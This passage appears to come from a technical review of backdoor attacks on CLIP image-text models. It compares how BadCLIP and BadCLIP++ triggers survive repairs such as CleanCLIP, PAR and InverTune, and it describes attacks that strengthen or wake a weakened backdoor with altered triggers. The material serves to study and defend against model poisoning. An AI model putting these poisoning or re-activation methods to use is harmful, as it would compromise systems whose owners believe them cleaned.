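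A linear classifier can test this explanation because it learns from labelled photographs, without captions. It will label a triggered image "banana" only if the encoder represents the image somewhat like a real banana. On released CLIP models, Liang found that BadCLIP's trigger worked on 99.1% of images with this classifier, while the noise patch worked on only 0.2%. BadCLIP's trigger still worked on 66.4% after CleanCLIP. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a later test by the same group gave 76.0% for BadCLIP without any repair.

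A trigger survives CleanCLIP better when it is optimised towards both the captions and the photographs than towards either alone. After cleaning, the attack success rate (ASR) was 87.6% for the trigger optimised towards both, 74.5% for the one optimised towards captions only, and 65.2% for the one optimised towards photographs only. All three had an ASR of at least 97% before cleaning.

Changing the source of the clean data didn't help much either. When Liang ran CleanCLIP on 100,000 pairs from SBU Captions instead of CC3M, BadCLIP's ASR was 87.2%, and accuracy fell to 49.5%.

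It is unclear how much of BadCLIP's success comes from the poisoning. Its trigger already resembles the target before poisoning, so it may fool a clean CLIP to some extent, as an adversarial patch does. Liang reports no ASR for the trigger on the clean model. If that ASR were 20%, for example, a repair that perfectly restored the original model would still leave an ASR of 20%.

### What repairs leave of BadCLIP

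The table collects results from several teams for BadCLIP on a ResNet-50, where the ASR without repair is about 98% to 99%.

| Repair | What it uses besides ordinary clean pairs | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text fine-tuning | Nothing | 92.5% |
| CleanCLIP | Altered copies of images and captions | 40.1% to 94.4% |
| PAR | A push away from the old embeddings | 17.8% to 30.4% |
| CleanerCLIP | Deliberately wrong captions | 1.6% to 17.9% |
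| InverTune | A reconstructed trigger | 0.5% |
| GARD | Adversarial examples | Under 1% |

The wide range of results for CleanCLIP partly reflects how well each team tuned it. The ranking of the methods still fits Liang's explanation. If clean pairs do little to weaken the backdoor, something else has to, and the two methods that come closest to removing it train on images that act like triggered ones.

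PAR's 30.4% is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. Its advantage over CleanCLIP nearly disappears on a ViT-B/32, where Singh and colleagues measured 18.2% after PAR and 19.6% after CleanCLIP. In caption retrieval on that encoder, they measured 27.1% after PAR and 28.5% after CleanCLIP.

TBAR's weight subtraction also nearly eliminates BadCLIP if the defender has the real trigger. Without the trigger, the defender has nothing to subtract, because DECREE does not detect BadCLIP.

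BadCLIP therefore resists some repairs but not all. An owner who suspects an optimised trigger has good reason to choose a method that searches for the backdoor or trains against adversarial examples.

### BadCLIP++

*BadCLIP++* (Liang, February 2026) presents a successor to BadCLIP meant to be harder to notice and harder to remove. It groups triggered images more tightly and places them closer to real images of the target. Its poisoned captions keep their original wording and add a reference to the target, so the image-caption pairs look less mismatched. An attacker who controls the training can also add loss terms that make the backdoor less sensitive to later changes in the weights.

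The table shows the ASR, in percent, after five repairs of a released ResNet-50 poisoned with 1,500 pairs among 500,000.

| Repair | Noise patch | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text fine-tuning | 64.5 | 92.5 | 99.99 |
| CleanCLIP | 17.1 | 89.6 | 99.98 |
| CleanerCLIP | 38.8 | 1.6 | 96.3 |
| TSC | 93.9 | 96.6 | 99.99 |
| UBT | 0.0 | 0.02 | 98.7 |

CleanerCLIP and UBT almost removed BadCLIP but barely affected BadCLIP++. UBT looks for poisoned pairs whose captions don't fit their images, so it probably failed because BadCLIP++ changed the captions. In a related test, a filter that uses a multimodal language model to check whether image and caption agree caught 89.2% of the noise-patch pairs but only 58.2% of the BadCLIP++ pairs. TSC also failed against BadCLIP++, but this is less informative because it hardly weakened the simple noise patch in this comparison either.

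The abstract reports an attack success rate (ASR) above 99.90% under nineteen defences, but the detailed results don't support this. It was 96.3% after CleanerCLIP and 0.4% after SafeCLIP, although SafeCLIP reduced accuracy to 15.2%. Many of the nineteen only detect a backdoor, poisoned data or triggered images, so they don't test whether the backdoor survives a repair.

The fine-tuning repairs were also fairly gentle. Each made ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs at a peak learning rate of 0.0000045. Singh and colleagues used a rate more than four times as high when they got CleanCLIP to remove more than half of BadCLIP's effect. The nineteen defences do not include PAR, InverTune or TBAR. BadCLIP++ clearly survives mild fine-tuning on clean pairs, but these results do not show that it would survive the methods that work best against BadCLIP.

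Detection results give some idea of how well TBAR might work. DECREE flagged 80% of the models with a noise patch, 30% of those with BadCLIP and 10% of those with BadCLIP++. A defender who relies on DECREE to reconstruct the trigger would therefore usually have no usable trigger for BadCLIP or BadCLIP++. InverTune may do better, since it searches differently and worked well against BadCLIP.

Liang also measured how much each part of the attack contributes, and the results matter for judging who could carry it out.

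| Version of the attack | ASR before repair | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original BadCLIP | 98.8% | 89.6% |
| BadCLIP++, poisoned data only | 98.9% | 81.1% |
| BadCLIP++, with control over training | 99.99% | 99.98% |

With only poisoned data, BadCLIP++ survives CleanCLIP slightly less well than the original BadCLIP. It persists almost perfectly only when the attacker also controls training. That risk is serious for someone who downloads a model from an unknown publisher, but an attacker who can only slip image-caption pairs into a web dataset lacks this control.

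### The argument that clean training preserves the backdoor

Liang also offers a mathematical argument for why clean fine-tuning does not weaken BadCLIP++. Let L_bd be the loss on triggered images paired with the target caption, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. One step of gradient descent on clean data, with learning rate η, changes this loss by at most

$$
\Delta L_{\text{bd}} \;\le\; -\eta\,\langle g_{\text{bd}},\,g_{\text{clean}}\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\|g_{\text{clean}}\|^2
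$$

Here g_bd and g_clean are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss with respect to the weights, and κ is an upper limit on the curvature of the backdoor loss. If the gradients point in similar directions, the first term is negative, and a step that improves the model on clean data tends to strengthen the backdoor as well. The second term works the other way but shrinks faster as η gets smaller. The backdoor loss therefore cannot rise as long as

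$$
\eta \;\le\; \frac{2\,\langle g_{\text{bd}},\,g_{\text{clean}}\rangle}{\kappa\,\|g_{\text{clean}}\|^2}
$$

To show that the gradients agree, Liang compares two distances between average embeddings. Let ε be the distance from the triggered images to the real bananas, and m the distance from the real bananas to images of other classes. The gradients cannot oppose each other if

$$
m > c\,\varepsilon
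$$

where c is at least 1 and measures how unevenly changes in the weights affect the embeddings. The intuition is simple. Clean training pulls real bananas away from other classes, and triggered images that lie close enough to the bananas move in the same direction.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. It shows that the triggered images gather at one point by treating their embeddings as freely movable, but a real attacker can change only the trigger. It also shows that this point approaches the embeddings of real banana images by assuming that the loss measuring the remaining distance can reach zero or tends towards it, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

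The inequality also covers only one small step, and only while the model still fits the poisoned pairs almost perfectly. Liang relies on the attacker's extra loss terms to maintain that fit, but a defender does not use those terms. CleanCLIP takes about 15,600 steps in this experiment, and PAR is designed to push the embeddings far from their starting point. The inequality also limits the backdoor loss, not the ASR.

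The measured gradients only weakly support this argument. For BadCLIP++, the average cosine between the two gradients was 0.035, an angle of 88 degrees, and the cosine was positive in 75% of batches. For the original BadCLIP, the average was −0.001 and the cosine was positive in 42% of batches, yet BadCLIP also survived CleanCLIP, with an ASR of 89.6%. A backdoor can apparently persist even if clean training does not reinforce it, as long as that training does not counteract it.

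By a rough calculation from Liang's figures, the inequality guarantees little. The estimated curvature for BadCLIP++ is 160,000. If the two gradients had the same length, the inequality would rule out a rise in the backdoor loss only at learning rates up to 2 × 0.035 / 160,000, or about 0.0000004. The repairs used a peak rate about ten times as high. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the repairs used an optimiser that rescales each step, but the theorem probably does not explain the persistence that Liang measured.

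### More than one round of fine-tuning

Several rounds of cleaning might remove a backdoor that survives one. The *BadCLIP++* experiments do not test this, because they compare separate runs of ten passes, each starting from the poisoned model.

After one round of CleanCLIP on BadCLIP++, the average cosine between the gradients was 0.045, and it was positive in 92% of batches, up from 75%. This suggests that a second round of CleanCLIP would probably do little against this backdoor.

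Extra training can help against other backdoors. A second round of InverTune helped on a model with four backdoors, and extra CleanCLIP passes helped against the striped patch. Two rounds of ten passes are not quite the same as one run of twenty, because the learning rate returns to its peak at the start of each round. Running both on the same poisoned model would show whether the restart matters.

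Adapting a cleaned model to a new task trains it again, and whether a backdoor survives may depend on the training data. After CleanCLIP fine-tuning on COCO, a caption about the target was still the best match for 58.9% of images with BadCLIP's trigger, compared with 98.5% after fine-tuning on SBU Captions. For BadCLIP++, the rate stayed above 96% with both datasets.

### Measuring what remains inside a repaired model

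Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, argue that many repairs put a backdoor to sleep without removing it. They measure what remains with a score called the backdoor existence coefficient, which compares a repaired model with its backdoored original and with a clean model:

1. Find the neurons in the backdoored model whose activations change most when an image contains the trigger.
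2. Record the activations of these neurons on triggered images in all three models.
3. For each layer, measure how similar the repaired model's activations are to those of the backdoored model, and do the same for the clean model. The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, gives 1 for identical activations.
4. Rescale the result so that the backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model 0, and average over the layers.

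In symbols,

$$
\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{\text{repaired}}-S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}{1-S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}
$$

where S is the similarity to the backdoored model in layer l, and N is the number of layers. For example, if the similarity in one layer is 0.8 for the repaired model and 0.3 for the clean one, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.71.

Zhu and colleagues plotted this score for small image classifiers after several repairs, and it often stayed high even where the ASR was close to zero. It was particularly high after FST, which resets the classifier's final layer. The reset probably cuts the link between the trigger and the target label but leaves the earlier layers' response to the trigger in place. Scores were lower after repairs that resemble training on adversarial examples.

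A high score does not prove that a dormant backdoor remains, because a repaired model inherits its weights from the backdoored one and the two may have similar activations for unrelated reasons. Computing the same score for neurons that do not respond to the trigger would show how much of the similarity is inherited. Still, in most cases the score correlated strongly with how easily Zhu and colleagues could reactivate the backdoor, so it seems to be a relevant measure.

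### Waking a backdoor in CLIP

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor was dormant by searching for a small change to the original trigger that would make it work again. They used the same change for all images and limited it to 5% of the brightness range for each pixel. They did not change the repaired model.

In small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, the average ASR after a repair called SAU was 2.1% with the original triggers and 91.5% with the altered ones. After FST, it was 2.4% with the original triggers and 96.5% with the altered ones. The higher figures assume that the attacker can inspect the repaired model. An attacker who could only send it images and read the scores reached 43.2% after SAU and 55.3% after FST.

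Zhu and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's released CLIP model and repaired it with image-text fine-tuning or CleanCLIP. The table shows the ASR in percent. "Direct" searches used the repaired model itself, and "transferred" searches used other repaired models as stand-ins.

| Repair and trigger | Before repair | After repair | Altered trigger, direct | Altered trigger, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
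| Image-text fine-tuning, noise patch | 96.7 | 64.6 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| Image-text fine-tuning, noise overlay | 97.7 | 49.8 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| Image-text fine-tuning, regular wave (SIG) | 77.7 | 30.9 | 92.6 | 88.0 |
| Image-text fine-tuning, TrojVQA | 98.2 | 82.1 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| CleanCLIP, noise patch | 96.7 | 17.3 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| CleanCLIP, noise overlay | 97.7 | 18.6 | 89.6 | 72.7 |
| CleanCLIP, regular wave (SIG) | 77.7 | 21.7 | 87.0 | 82.6 |
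| CleanCLIP, TrojVQA | 98.2 | 49.8 | 87.4 | 78.3 |

After CleanCLIP, altering the trigger raised the average attack success rate from 26.8% to 80.5% when the attacker had access to the repaired model, and to 70.2% when they did not. The second result is more worrying because an attacker who knows roughly how the owner cleaned the model would not need a copy of it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the triggers transferred well between models because the two repairs are so similar. A repair unlike the one used on the attacker's stand-in models might therefore be safer.

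But these backdoors were not really dormant, since even the best repair in the table left an ASR of 17.3%, well above the 5% mark. The experiment shows that an attacker can strengthen a weakened backdoor in CLIP, but not that one can be reactivated after its ASR has fallen to nearly zero, as happened in the small classifiers.

To get that evidence, someone would have to run the same search on CLIP models repaired with InverTune, TBAR or GARD, which leave a much lower ASR. GARD may resist the search best, because it trains the model against similar small image changes. PAR would also be worth testing on the noise overlay, where it leaves an ASR of 0%.

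### Telling a woken backdoor from an adversarial example

An altered trigger may work for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, because searching for such a trigger can also produce an adversarial example.

The results for the regular wave justify this concern. The original wave worked on 77.7% of images before any repair, while the altered version worked on 87.0% to 92.6% when the search had access to the repaired model. Reactivating the old backdoor should at best restore its original strength, so the alteration must add an effect of its own.

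As a control, Zhu and colleagues applied the same search to small classifiers that had never been poisoned and compared the results, averaged over attacks and repairs. The figures below assume access to the model.

| Network and dataset | ASR on clean models | ASR on repaired models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 8.9 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 31.3 points |
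| ResNet-18, GTSRB (traffic signs) | 53.3% | 67.1% | 13.8 points |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 16.4 points |
| Average | 61.7% | 79.3% | 17.6 points |

The altered triggers fooled clean models 61.7% of the time, so most of their success did not require a backdoor. The repaired models were consistently more vulnerable, which suggests that part of the backdoor remained, but their average difference from clean models is far smaller than the rise from a few percent to over 90%. For an attacker who can only query the model, the average success rate was 41.4% on clean models and 53.4% on repaired ones.

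The difference was largest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, compared with 10 in CIFAR-10. Pushing images into one particular class is probably harder when there are more classes, which would make a leftover backdoor more useful to the attacker. If so, the difference might be large for CLIP on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Sun and colleagues' trigger search also suggests this, because it found almost nothing that worked on a clean CLIP, although its extra penalties made it more restricted.

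Zhu and colleagues' control covers only the small classifiers. A convincing control for CLIP would apply the same repair to a never-poisoned model, then run the same search with the same starting trigger, target label and limit on changes. The control needs the same repair because fine-tuning may itself make CLIP easier or harder to fool. The difference in ASR between this model and the repaired backdoored one would then be a fair estimate of the backdoor's contribution.

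A second check needs only the repaired model. The search can start from the original trigger but aim at other labels, such as "strawberry" or "refrigerator". If these are as easy to reach as "banana", the altered trigger is probably an ordinary adversarial example. If "banana" is much easier, the old association has probably survived. The check should use several other labels because some classes are easier to reach even in a clean model.

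A successful attack harms users whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on whether the attack exploits a dormant backdoor, which calls for a better repair, or uses ordinary adversarial examples, which call for a model that is more robust in general. Zhu and colleagues tested adding random noise to the input images of small classifiers, but this is a poor substitute for either remedy. After FST, the strongest noise reduced the altered trigger's ASR only to 58.2%, while clean accuracy fell to 67.2%.

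### Planting a removed backdoor again

A repaired model might also relearn its old backdoor more easily than a clean model would learn a new one. The weights could retain features that respond to the trigger, so a few poisoned pairs could reconnect them to the target. This would matter to an owner who cleans a model and later trains it on new web data.

A few poisoned pairs are enough to plant a backdoor in a model that has never been poisoned, so a backdoor that returns after a few pairs is not by itself evidence of relearning. Demonstrating relearning would require training a repaired model and a never-poisoned one on the same small numbers of poisoned pairs and comparing how quickly the attack success rate rises.

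Verma and colleagues' test doesn't show whether five poisoned pairs can restore a backdoor that cleaning has removed. The pairs were in the cleaning set, so they may have preserved the old backdoor instead. Adding the same five pairs after a successful repair would separate the two effects.

Singh and colleagues tested whether a cleaned model can be cleaned again after someone re-poisons it. They had reason to doubt it, because PAR's loss pushes a model away from its current poisoned state but not from older ones. During the second cleaning, the original backdoored model could satisfy the loss, since it is far from the current state and still matches images with captions. PAR might therefore remove the new poisoning by bringing back the old one.

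Singh and colleagues poisoned a model with a striped overlay, cleaned it with PAR, then poisoned it again and applied PAR a second time. They report that the second repair cleaned the model perfectly and that the model did not return to its original backdoored state.

This is encouraging for owners who expect to clean a model repeatedly. But the striped overlay is one of the triggers PAR removes most easily, and the striped patch would be a harder test. The experiment also measures whether a second repair succeeds rather than how easily the backdoor came back, and a model could relearn its backdoor quickly and still be easy to clean.

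### How far the results carry over

The clearest evidence for dormant backdoors comes from small classifiers and may not apply to CLIP. Zhu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the classifiers' training images but only 0.3% of the image-caption pairs for CLIP. The classifiers also learned a fixed set of labels, and most of the repairs tested on them were designed for that setting. A CLIP repair has to preserve the match between images and captions, which may limit how much it can change the model and leave more of the backdoor behind. On the other hand, a backdoor learned from a smaller share of poisoned data may leave less to reactivate.

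The evidence on CLIP is also limited because the main results for BadCLIP and BadCLIP++, the re-activation tests and PAR's re-poisoning test all use released models that researchers poisoned by fine-tuning. These models had trained on 400 million image-text pairs before they were poisoned, so weights without the backdoor exist close to the poisoned ones, and a repair may only have to move the model back towards them. A model poisoned during pretraining has no earlier clean state, and its features may have formed around the trigger from the start. Lasting removal could therefore be harder for such a model than these experiments suggest.

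But poisoning the pretraining data is also harder for the attacker, because BadCLIP's trigger is optimised against a finished model, which does not exist yet when the attacker plants the data. The attacker could use a similar public model instead. Liang tested triggers optimised on a ResNet-50 by using them to poison other models, without the extra loss terms. With a linear classifier, the BadCLIP++ trigger worked on 98.7% of images for a ViT-B/32 and on 77% to 86% for three other kinds of image-text model. These figures were measured before any repair, so they show that the attack transfers to other models but not that it survives cleaning in those models.

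The experiments that directly tested poisoned pretraining data used small models and simple triggers, and none tried to reactivate the backdoor or implant it again after cleaning.

A more realistic test would train two medium-sized CLIP models from scratch on the same data, except that one dataset would also contain an optimised trigger. Researchers could then repair both models in the same way, search both for altered triggers, and train both on a few poisoned pairs. The model pretrained without the trigger would serve as the control both for reactivating the backdoor with altered triggers and for relearning it from poisoned pairs. This test would require two pretraining runs instead of one.
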